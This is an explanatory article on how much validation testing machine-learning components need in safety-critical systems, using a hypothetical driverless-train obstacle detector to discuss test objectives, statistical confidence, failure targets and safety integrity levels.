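# How much validation testing machine-learning systems need in safety-critical use

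## What validation testing is and why machine learning changes it

Validation testing is checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. This testing is long and expensive for safety-critical systems, such as train brakes, aircraft flight controls and reactor shutdown systems, because a failure can injure or kill people. Engineers have become very good at building these systems. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory bodies, cites an airline safety record for 2022 that works out to one fatal accident in roughly 25,000 years of daily flying.

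Machine learning is now being used in the same kinds of machine. A learned program, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions that somebody wrote, and it will sometimes be wrong. Someone has to decide how much testing is enough for a component that everybody expects to fail occasionally.

### Validation, verification and the validation set

Engineers pair validation with verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that a system meeting those requirements is the one people needed. The National Academies committee summarizes the difference as whether the team built the system correctly (verification) and whether it built the right system (validation).

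A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the requirement for a train's obstacle detector is to report any object taller than half a metre. A detector could meet that perfectly and let the train run over a person lying on the track. The mistake sits in the requirement, so no amount of checking against the requirement will find it. (Even specialists blur the two words: a later chapter of the same National Academies report explains verification as "validating that the system meets specified requirements".)

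Machine-learning developers use "validation" in yet another sense. They usually train a model on one portion of their data, use a second portion, called the "validation set", to compare versions and choose settings, and keep a third for a final score. The validation set is therefore a tool for building the model. A developer who picked a model because it scored well on that set cannot use the same score as independent evidence that the model works.

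*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued in January 2025 by the FDA, the American medical-device regulator, acknowledges that the AI community uses "validation" for data curation or model tuning, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FDA uses the word in its engineering sense, which RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, summarises as confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. This is the sense that matters for safety, but a company that calls its model "validated" may only mean that it has finished tuning.

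### An invented train, and the terms it needs

In a hypothetical example, a driverless train uses a camera and a neural network to detect obstacles on the track, and it brakes when the network detects one. The railway will accept the detector if it misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000, and it requires test evidence for this at 95% confidence.

Each obstacle on the track is a *demand*, an occasion on which the system has to act correctly. The detector's *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it misses a randomly drawn obstacle in real use. The *target*, 1 in 1,000, is the highest failure probability at which the safety argument still holds.

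Some functions, such as the train's speed control, run continuously. Their natural measure is a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, uses failures per demand for functions that act on request and failures per hour for continuous ones. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how often demands arrive.

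The *confidence level* is the term that people most often misread. In any finite test, the obstacles may happen to be easy ones, which makes the detector look better than it is. A 95% confidence level describes how well the test procedure guards against such luck. If the railway repeated the whole test many times with fresh obstacles, and each time calculated an upper limit for the miss probability, at least 95 in 100 of those limits would be correct. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it more loosely as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its condition, which is how most people understand it. Strictly, that is a different claim about the one system being tested, and it requires an assumption about how good the system was likely to be before the test began.

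The claim must also specify the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as place, weather, light and speed. For the detector, it might be one particular line, by day and by night, in rain but not in dense fog, up to a set speed. Tests inside that domain don't support any claim about how the detector performs in dense fog. The National Academies committee points out that something also has to detect when dense fog sets in, and if that is another learned component, it will make mistakes too.

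All of this goes into an *assurance case* (or safety case), a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The detector's test result would be one piece of evidence for one claim in that argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for such a case, with evidence and reasoning behind every safety claim.

### Repairing faults and measuring errors

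Software testing usually assumes that someone can write down the right answer. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by NASA researcher Goodloe, describes how this works in civil aviation. Analysts work out the requirements and hazards, then refine them into what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to settle what the program must do with a given input. If a condition ψ holds when the program starts, a condition φ must hold when it stops. Testers choose inputs and compare the program's output with the result the specification requires.

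The train's doors are a good example. They must stay shut whenever the train moves faster than 3 km/h. A tester sets the speed to 3.1 km/h, presses the button and expects nothing to happen. If the doors open, a programmer reads the code, finds a wrong comparison, corrects it and runs the tests again. Littlewood and Wright note that safety-critical software is commonly required to have every known fault removed. The last test before service is then a fixed number of cases that the program must get through without a single failure. If it fails, the engineers repair the fault and must decide how long the next test should be.

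Suppose the obstacle detector misses a fallen branch. The developers can't correct a line of code to fix this, because the network consists of millions or billions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusted to reduce errors on example images, and no single number represents branches. The National Academies committee considers it impossible to inspect the inside of such a model for gaps and errors. The developers can add pictures of branches and train again, which may well help, but this produces a different model. EEJournal's *When Lives Depend on Your Machine-Learned Model* explains that swapping good data points for other good ones changes the result, and that merely reordering them probably does too. The new detector may detect branches but fail at something the old one could do, so the tests the old one passed don't show that the new one would pass them.

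The expected result is also hard to define. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird for a program that sorts pictures of birds. The railway has the same difficulty with "obstacle". A cow on the rails is an obstacle and a sheet of newspaper is not, but a tarpaulin, or a shopping trolley standing just beside the rail, is harder to classify. Testers can settle such cases picture by picture, using labels that people add by hand and sometimes get wrong, but those labels specify the expected result only for those pictures. According to the National Academies committee, the examples are the specification of a learned component, and that specification stays incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly, so that an input between two known ones gets a response between theirs.

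Machine learning does not always cause these problems. Goodloe's counterexample is ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write down the right answers and check a learned version against them. They could check a network that calculated the train's braking distance in the same way, because they can work out the expected result from physics. Perception is the hard case, and it is also where engineers most want machine learning, because nothing else performs as well.

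Mathematical proof does not rescue the detector either, at least not yet. There is one property of image classifiers that people can state exactly. Take an image x₀ and a small distance δ; the network N is locally robust there if every image x within that distance gets the same label:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀).

Researchers have tools that can prove this for small networks, but the proofs cover only changes of at most δ in the pixels, which do not include rain on a lens. The National Academies committee found that, as of the end of 2024, the methods did not scale to large networks. It concluded that verification has to rely on testing.

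Some errors always remain. Training rarely brings the error to zero even on the training images, and doing so would not guarantee correct results on new ones. Learned models tend to do better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. They also pick up accidental cues. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The aviation practice of removing every known fault is of little use for a component like this, but the railway can find out how often the detector misses. Goodloe says that for inputs a model has not seen, "at best there is some statistical argument to be made".

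Conventional software also goes into service with undiscovered faults, and Ladkin and Littlewood apply this kind of statistics to it. They warn that statistics alone are rarely sufficient, and that an assessor usually needs to know the design and the requirements too. The statistics still work for a trained network, under the same conditions, but most of that other knowledge is missing, so the safety argument has to rely more on testing.

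### The gap between the two professions

The best image-recognition model that the National Academies committee cites correctly classifies 97.0% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That is an error rate of 3%, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee does not believe that existing machine-learning methods alone can close this gap.

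The comparison is rough. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper, and another chapter of the same report uses 95%. The 10⁻⁹ has no unit, so it could mean failures per hour, per demand or per picture. Mislabelling an obstacle also differs from missing it, since a detector that mistakes a cow for a horse still stops the train. The detector also gets many pictures of the cow as the train approaches. These figures are therefore a poor measure of the gap's size, but it seems hard to dispute that the gap is large. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research organisation, still wrote in March 2026 that state-of-the-art machine learning was difficult or impossible to integrate into safety-critical applications.

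The invented detector shows how engineers can handle such a gap. At 97% it would miss 30 obstacles in 1,000, and the railway wants it to miss at most 1. That is very hard for a vision model to achieve, but far less strict than one in a billion. Other parts of the train have to make up the difference. The National Academies committee recommends designing the whole system to reach the required failure rate even though the learned component cannot, for instance by adding radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for cases in which the camera fails.

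Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different habits, according to two committee members cited in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at accuracy in the average case, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict the domain until the system is safe enough within it, whereas machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works everywhere.

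Machine-learning evaluation mostly measures a model's accuracy on its task in isolation, but the railway needs to know how the detector behaves with the railway's own camera, computer and brakes, on its own line, year after year. The National Academies committee calls methods for evaluating a complete system in its place of use "largely a green field".

### What "we ran 10,000 tests" leaves open

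Suppose the detector's maker tells the railway that it ran 10,000 tests and the detector passed. The railway cannot use that number until the maker has answered three questions.

The meaning of a test result depends on how the test cases were chosen. If the maker sampled 10,000 separate obstacles as they would turn up in service and the detector missed none, the result is strong evidence that it is reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood give about 3,000 failure-free demands as enough to support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 demands at 95% confidence. If the 10,000 were video frames of one wheelbarrow on one afternoon, the railway has evidence about only one demand. If the engineers were looking for weaknesses and filled the test with grey objects at dusk, any miss is useful to find, but the share of misses is a poor guide to how often the detector would fail in ordinary running.

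How much testing a system needs depends on how bad a failure would be. The same detector could advise a human driver who is also watching the track, or it could be the only thing that applies the brakes on a full passenger train with nobody in the cab. Ten thousand good tests might be more than enough in the first case and far too few in the second. The FDA likewise says in its draft that it intends to take a risk-based approach to deciding what testing an AI-enabled device needs.

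**Why did the maker set the tests up as it did?** The maker had to choose a version of the model, a camera, a place, a set of obstacles and a scoring rule, and any of these can determine the outcome. Suppose the train needs 600 metres to stop, and the maker scored a pass whenever the detector reported the obstacle before the train reached it. A report at 50 metres would count as a pass, and the 10,000 passes could include thousands of collisions. Other choices may have good reasons behind them. For example, a maker may have tested on a closed track because no railway will let anyone put obstacles in front of passenger trains. The railway can examine that reason, then ask how the closed track differs from the line where the train will run.

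## The objective of a test: what the result is supposed to show

The railway wants evidence that the detector misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000. The maker's engineers may have run their 10,000 tests for another reason, such as to find weaknesses to fix before delivery, to check that the new version beat the old one, or to find out how much dirt on the lens the detector could cope with. These are all sensible reasons to test, but they need different test cases, and a miss means something different in each.

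Most testing has one of five objectives: finding faults, estimating a failure rate, showing that the failure rate is below a target, showing that the system is at least as good as a human or an older system, and checking how the system behaves under disturbance.

### Finding faults

A tester who wants to find faults should pick the cases that are most likely to make the detector fail, such as grey objects, dusk, heavy rain and animals lying down. Many misses can share one cause, so the tester should count causes rather than misses. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, a talk on software testing, Briand (2022) describes a method that groups a network's errors by the parts of the image that drove each result, which gives developers findings they can act on. His example is a network that identifies where a driver is looking. One group of errors came from images of closed eyes,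 which the training images did not cover properly. Another came from images of eyes looking straight ahead, for which the developers had forgotten to provide a category.

Briand also describes a search for faults in a car's emergency braking system. An algorithm steered a simulator towards dangerous encounters with pedestrians, and 21% of the 1,200 simulated situations were critical. This is not a failure rate, because the search favoured dangerous situations. The researchers then split the situations by the pedestrian's speed and direction and the shape of the road. In one group 69% were critical, and in another only 2%. The engineers thought these groups would help them debug the system and warn drivers.

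A search for faults has no natural end. The tester can reasonably stop when no known kind of search finds new causes of failure, but that result doesn't show how often the detector will fail in service.

### Estimating a rate and showing that it is low enough

To estimate the miss probability, the tester needs obstacles in the same proportions as on the line. The tester counts each miss and can stop testing when the estimate is precise enough for the decision that depends on it.

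A set full of hard cases gives the wrong answer here. Suppose that 5% of the obstacles on the line are grey objects at dusk, and that the detector misses 1 in 100 of those and 1 in 2,000 of everything else. Its miss probability in service is

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.000975,

which is just inside the target. A tester looking for faults might build a set of 1,000 obstacles with 800 grey ones at dusk, and should expect about 8 misses. That is a useful collection for the developers. As an estimate it is eight times too high, and the railway would reject a detector that meets its target. A random sample of 1,000 obstacles would produce about one miss, from which the developers would learn very little.

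Testers can correct for the mix of cases in a test set if they know how common each kind of case is in actual use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would report 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would report 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs. If both testers weighted their results by that ratio, they would both get 90.7%, the program's accuracy in Germany.

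A more elaborate version of this correction allows one test set to serve both purposes. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) starts with a large pool of unlabelled images from real use. Its method usually picks images that the network seems likely to get wrong, for instance because they look unlike the training images, and picks the rest at random. The accuracy estimate then gives less weight to images that were more likely to be picked. In experiments with four networks and three datasets, the method found 5 to 30 times more errors than existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. *DeepSample* (2024) develops a family of such methods. They all need a pool of images from real use, which is a problem for the train because obstacles on the track are rare.

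Showing that the miss rate is below a target is a more limited aim than estimating the rate. If the detector detects 3,000 randomly chosen obstacles without a miss, the railway has evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it still doesn't know whether the true rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million. The railway should fix the number of tests and the number of permitted misses in advance, and stop when it has run those tests. If the plan permits no misses, a single miss means the test has failed to show that the detector meets the target, although the detector may still meet it.

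### Comparing systems and disturbing them

Wiesbrock remarks that an AI system is useful because it is statistically better than the alternatives. For the railway, the alternative may be a human driver or the radar system it already owns. A fair test presents the detector and the alternative with the same obstacles in the same conditions. If the alternative is a driver, the driver should be working an ordinary shift, since people concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. Only the obstacles that one detects and the other misses help to show which is better. The railway can stop testing when these cases show that the detector is better, or at least not worse by more than an agreed margin.

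A detector that misses fewer obstacles than the driver may still miss too many. If the driver misses 20 obstacles in 5,000 and the detector misses 12, the detector's miss rate is 2.4 in 1,000, but the railway wanted at most 1 in 1,000.

To test how the detector behaves under disturbance, the tester takes pictures it handles correctly and adds increasing amounts of fog, sensor noise or dirt. The amount at which the detector starts to fail shows how much margin it has. A failure matters if that much disturbance can occur inside the operational design domain. The tester can stop after covering each disturbance that the domain allows, up to its maximum strength there and somewhat beyond.

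Some researchers test with adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes designed to fool the network. Briand notes that these are often unrealistic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that disturbances do not need a separate category, and considers a failure under disturbance to be a sign that the developers defined the operating conditions badly. If wet snow covers the lens on five days a year, then pictures from those days belong in the calculation of the ordinary failure probability, weighted as five days of the year. This seems right for the final figure, but the railway would still want to know what happens on those five days, which an average over the year won't show.

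### Should testers look for defects or measure rates?

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, argue for defect-based testing, a method from ordinary software engineering. Testers list the kinds of defect they expect, such as division by zero, and write the tests most likely to expose them. Sahu and Carlan consider it infeasible to measure a miss rate on data that covers every situation a car or train could meet, because the data set would be far too large.

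Sahu and Carlan call a data set adequate when it uncovers defects of every kind that the engineers have identified as safety-critical. For a learned component, these might include sensitivity to noise, or weather that is missing from the test images. The tester adds images aimed at one kind of defect and measures the model's score again. If the score drops, the new images were worth adding, and the tester can move on to another kind.

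A stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of the signs in a standard German collection and 32.6% after artificial snow was added to the images. Another network marks out the track in pictures taken from trains and trams. Its test images included sun, rain and cloud but no fog. Artificial fog reduced the average overlap between the areas it marked and the correct areas from 57.68% to 43.87%, and random noise reduced it to below 5%.

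Wiesbrock argues that a single counterexample cannot show whether a system has the promised quality. Researchers can apparently always find a picture that a network gets wrong, and a customer may be satisfied with a network that errs once in 10,000 cases. In his view, only statistics on representative cases can show whether the system is good enough and provide a rule for when to stop testing.

A strong answer to the claim that measurement is infeasible is that a random sample does not have to cover every situation. The 3,000 tests that support a claim of 1 in 1,000 are enough whether the line has ten kinds of obstacle or ten million, as long as the sample is random. Sahu and Carlan's criterion also has a weakness, because it rewards any image that lowers the score. They generated synthetic pictures to trigger patterns of neuron activity that the test images had not produced, and the stop-sign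 recogniser missed 98.33% of them. The score can't show whether the recogniser has a grave weakness or the pictures resemble nothing that a car will ever encounter. Sahu and Carlan do accept that engineers should check whether adversarial pictures could occur in the operational design domain.

The best reply from those who test to find defects is that a random sample represents only the conditions its designers knew about. Guerriero and colleagues similarly warn that testers who only imitate expected use will overestimate accuracy if real use differs. If the maker collected its pictures of obstacles during a mild winter, further statistical analysis of those pictures will not reveal a problem with snow, but a few snowy pictures might. Although the developers would have no line of code to correct, the railway could then ask for retraining, keep the train in the depot when it snows, or add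 a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. When Sahu and Carlan added such a monitor, the recogniser missed 7.9% of the snowy signs that the monitor let through.

A group of counterexamples with a common cause can show a lot about a system, although Wiesbrock is right that an isolated one shows little. His own example of a system that may miss at most 1 person in 100 million supports this. The system misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin, and the average just about meets the requirement. Wiesbrock concludes that the system must meet the requirement for each group separately. Someone must then choose which groups to check, and searching for defects is a good way to find them.

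The two positions overlap. Sahu and Carlan describe their method as complementary to random testing, and Wiesbrock recommends looking for weaknesses inside the network before the statistical tests begin. For the detector, it makes sense to look for defects first, retrain, and then measure the final version on fresh random obstacles. The disagreement matters more when the target is something like one in a billion, because nobody can run enough random tests to show that, so engineers have to rely on finding defects and on other kinds of evidence.

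### Which failures to count

A detector that triggers the brakes all the time never misses an obstacle, so the railway needs a limit on false alarms as well as on misses. False alarms can also injure people, since emergency braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. It makes sense to count misses per obstacle, because a miss can only happen when there is an obstacle, and false alarms per hour or per kilometre, because they can happen anywhere on an empty line. A log that records only "failure" does not distinguish misses from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

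Missing a person does more harm than missing a cardboard box. If the railway counts both as obstacles and the test includes many boxes, a detector that is very good at detecting boxes can have an acceptable overall miss rate while missing too many people. The railway could limit its target to obstacles where a collision could injure someone or derail the train, or set a separate target for people.

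Many model errors never become hazards. Briand defines a system failure as a violation of one of the system's requirements, and points out that whether one occurs depends on the safety measures around the model as well as on the model's mistakes. One of his examples is a network that locates 27 points on a driver's face, which a car can use to detect drowsiness. If the network misplaces one point, the car may be able to use others instead. Similarly, the detector can miss a fallen tree in one picture without causing harm, as long as it reports the tree while the train can still stop.

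A miss rate per picture is therefore a different quantity from a miss rate per obstacle, and the safety target applies to obstacles.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

Pai shows how to derive one quantity from the other, using the example of an aircraft system that warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The system uses a camera to look for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis.

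The calculation starts with the severity of a failed warning, which the safety assessment rates as minor because the pilots are supposed to be watching for the signs themselves. Aviation guidance accepts a minor failure at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The engineers divide this allowance among the components using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the component failures that could cause it. They allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halve this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because an average flight passes two signs. The learned component may therefore fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

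The aircraft's speed and braking power and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images before it is too late. The software confirms a sign when the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12, so it takes 7 misses to cause a failure. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent of each other, the requirement is

P(sign not confirmed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ < 2 × 10⁻⁴,

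where C(12, i) is the number of ways in which i misses can fall among 12 images. The limit is reached at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. Thus a system that may fail in fewer than 2 of 10,000 cases needs a network that detects the sign in only 9 images out of 10.

The same rule would work well for the train. If its software required 6 detections in 12 pictures, the detector could miss an obstacle in almost 16% of pictures and still meet the target of 1 in 1,000.

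But this depends on the images being independent, and they are not. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign either in all 12 images or in none. A miss rate of 10% per image then means the system misses 10% of the signs, which is 500 times what the safety assessment allows.

Pai acknowledges that real images break the assumption, but argues that the engineers use it only to set the requirements and must check the finished component with realistic, correlated images. This is a reasonable way to get a first number for the developers. However, detecting 90% of signs in separate pictures does not show that a network meets the safety requirement. To show that, the engineers have to test whole approaches to a sign, and the railway has to test whole approaches to an obstacle. Pai also leaves out false alarms,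 and says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

The main benefit of the method is that it derives the required accuracy from the hazard. Without that derivation, a developer is likely to set the requirement at whatever accuracy the model reaches, and nobody can say whether 97% is far too low or higher than necessary.

### Deciding the correct answer

To count failures, someone has to know what the detector should have done in each test. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer.

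Determining the correct answer is a small problem on a closed track, because the staff know what they put on the rails. A simulator also records every object it places, although Briand adds that this works only if the simulation is realistic enough. Testers can also reuse an old answer. If they add light fog to a picture of a cow on the track, the correct answer is still "obstacle". If the fog is thick enough to hide the cow, it is unclear what a camera could be expected to report.

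People have to label ordinary pictures by hand. This is slow and expensive, which is why Guerriero and colleagues try hard to use few tests. When the target is strict, labelling mistakes matter a great deal. Suppose the labellers mark an obstacle on 5 in every 1,000 pictures of empty track. A perfect detector would disagree with them each time, and anyone who counted these disagreements as misses could conclude that it had failed. The maker can have a second person check every disagreement, which will remove most of these errors, but this won't catch pictures on which the labeller and the detector agree and are both wrong. The labels are likely to be worst on the same pictures as the detector, because a grey dog at dusk is hard for people to see too.

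Establishing the correct answer is harder still in service, because the detector's own actions change what happens. Salako and Muhammad discuss a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, and nothing else interferes, the recordings of the next few seconds show whether that was right. If it intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from the recorded data, often with a simulation, and the answer then depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad want the rule for deciding the correct answer to be fixed beforehand and applied without regard to the monitor's score. Their statistical analysis treats the resulting answers as correct, and they acknowledge that they have not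 modelled the uncertainty in them.

Suppose the train brakes at dusk and the staff find nothing on the track. The detector may have reacted to a shadow, or to a deer that ran away when it heard the train. On another evening, the detector misses a deer on the rails, which wanders off before the train arrives. The first event is logged as a probable false alarm, but the second is discovered only if somebody watches the recordings of uneventful journeys.

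## Criticality: from the harm a failure can do to a target

The railway's limit of 1 missed obstacle in 1,000 should follow from the harm a miss could do. Engineers derive such a limit by estimating how severe an accident would be, how often the system has to act, and how likely someone or something is to avert the accident after the system fails.

The railway in the example runs 20 driverless trains and will accept one harmful collision with an obstacle in 40 years, which is one in 800 train-years. That figure is a judgement about what passengers should have to put up with, and no calculation supplies it. Each train meets about two dangerous obstacles a year. When a train fails to stop, about half of these encounters still end without harm, because the deer jumps clear or the person gets off the track. If p is the probability that the train fails to stop for a dangerous obstacle, then

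2 × p × 0.5 ≤ 1/800, so p ≤ 0.00125.

The engineers then divide this allowance of 1.25 failures in 1,000 among the components. A failure of any one of them can keep the train from braking, so their failure probabilities add up. The engineers reserve 0.25 in 1,000 for the brakes, the computer and the wiring, which leaves 1 in 1,000 for the detector.

If a collision could derail a full train at high speed, the railway might accept one only every 80,000 train-years, and every limit would become 100 times stricter. An attendant in the cab would loosen the limits. If the attendant brakes in time for nine in ten of the obstacles that the detector misses, the detector may miss 1 in 100. But if the attendant brakes in time for only five in ten, the limit is 2 in 1,000, so overestimating the attendant can make the target five times too loose. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026),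 warned in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that operators may trust a learned system too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Integrity levels in industry, cars and aircraft

Most standards sort functions into a few levels so that engineers do not have to agree on an exact target for each function. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with one target band for functions that act on demand and another for functions that run continuously.

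| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

On IEC 61508's per-demand scale, the detector's limit of 1 in 1,000 lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. However, the standard reserves that scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and each train meets two dangerous obstacles a year, so the hourly scale applies. If a train runs 5,000 hours a year and its detector is exactly at the limit, it would miss dangerous obstacles at a rate of 2 × 0.001 / 5,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the middle of SIL 2. A maker who advertises a "SIL 3 detector" should therefore state which scale it used and how many obstacles it assumed.

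ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, its exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous) and its controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm). Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E1, very rare situations, to E4, situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% would.

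The standard assigns the level in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A steering fault that makes the car swerve into oncoming traffic scores S3, E4 and C3, so it is ASIL D. Each step in exposure or controllability stands for about a factor of ten, so adding the digits roughly multiplies the probabilities. A driverless vehicle gets little credit for controllability because it has no driver to cope with the failure.

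Aviation uses five categories of severity. For large airliners, the usual figures are:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ | C |
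| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | none | E |

The one-in-a-billion baseline that the National Academies committee cites without a unit presumably comes from the figure for catastrophic failures. The *development assurance level* (DAL) in the last column determines how rigorously engineers must develop the equipment. A failure of Pai's airport-sign detector was only minor. If the same network applied the brakes with no pilot watching, its failure could belong in a much stricter category.

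### A number that software does not have to meet

Ladkin and Littlewood point out that in IEC 61508 a SIL comes with a reliability requirement for the safety function, but when software performs part of that function, the standard recommends development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate the software's share of the reliability. Yet the function cannot meet its requirement if the software fails too often, so the software has an implicit reliability requirement of its own. Ladkin and Littlewood think that demonstrating this reliability should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which developers have adequately done so to assessors.

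The other schemes have the same gap. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, but none for software. In aviation, according to Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024), engineers treat only hardware as subject to random failure. They do not quantify software reliability, but assume that recognised development methods reduce the risk of a harmful error to an acceptable level. The risk calculation then usually covers only the hardware that runs the software and the software's inputs.

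Leaving software out of the calculation can distort it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C a rate of 10⁻⁵. Engineers commonly enter an implausibly low figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which gives

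10⁻³¹ × 10⁻² + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Nearly all the risk then seems to come from C, so the engineers work on improving C. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the result is

10⁻² × 10⁻² + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The system is then 11 times less reliable than the engineers thought, and C accounts for less than a tenth of its failures. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, notes that assuming an extremely high failure rate for software causes similar problems. He considers an estimate within a factor of ten good enough for useful decisions.

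The railway would make the same mistake if it treated the detector as perfect. It would calculate 0.25 failures in 1,000 instead of 1.25, and would probably spend its money on better brakes.

### Can careful development replace measurement?

The schemes leave out the number because their authors think that good development practice makes it unnecessary. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Software does not wear out, so it fails only where someone made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code.
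2. People can find these mistakes, because they can read the design and the code and trace each part to a requirement.
3. The more rigorously they work, the fewer dangerous mistakes remain.
4. The rest of the system can tolerate the mistakes that they overlook.
5. Software that people developed in this way has a good record in service.

It follows that software is reliable enough for its level if the developers worked with the rigour that the level demands.

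A trained network doesn't wear out either. Pai observes that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. But it may still miss a fallen branch without anyone having made a mistake, even if the developers chose sensible images, labelled them correctly and ran the training without a bug. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) therefore separates faults in the software and hardware that execute a model from insufficiencies in the trained model itself. Existing standards can deal with the faults, but they are not well suited to preventing or detecting the insufficiencies.

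The lack of wear is not a reason to avoid probabilities. Pai defines a network's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) Pr(x),

where Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The element of chance lies in which obstacle turns up next. Conventional software has a failure probability in exactly the same sense. Pai accordingly includes the network's errors in the fault tree, which he acknowledges is a departure from aviation practice.

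The claim that people can find mistakes by reading is the one that fails most clearly for machine learning. Engineers can trace source code to functional requirements, but they can neither understand a learned design directly nor trace it to what the function needs, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard for machine learning. A reviewer can still check the training program, the labels and the code that runs the network by reading them, but not the trained weights that determine when a vehicle brakes.

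More rigorous work probably reduces misses, because careful developers would notice that they had no pictures of snow, or that two labellers disagreed about tarpaulins. However, nobody can say how much an extra review of the labels would lower the miss rate. Even for ordinary code, engineers rely on judgement to link a list of methods to a band such as 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and they have much less experience with learned components. The strongest case for rigour may be that it makes measurements more trustworthy. If the developers keep the test images out of the training process and record which version they tested, the railway has much more reason to believe the result.

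A train or aircraft can tolerate a network's errors in the same ways as other errors, for instance with a second sensor or a mechanical backup. This works only if the backup does not fail when the network does. The safety argument has to rely more on these protections when its other parts are weak.

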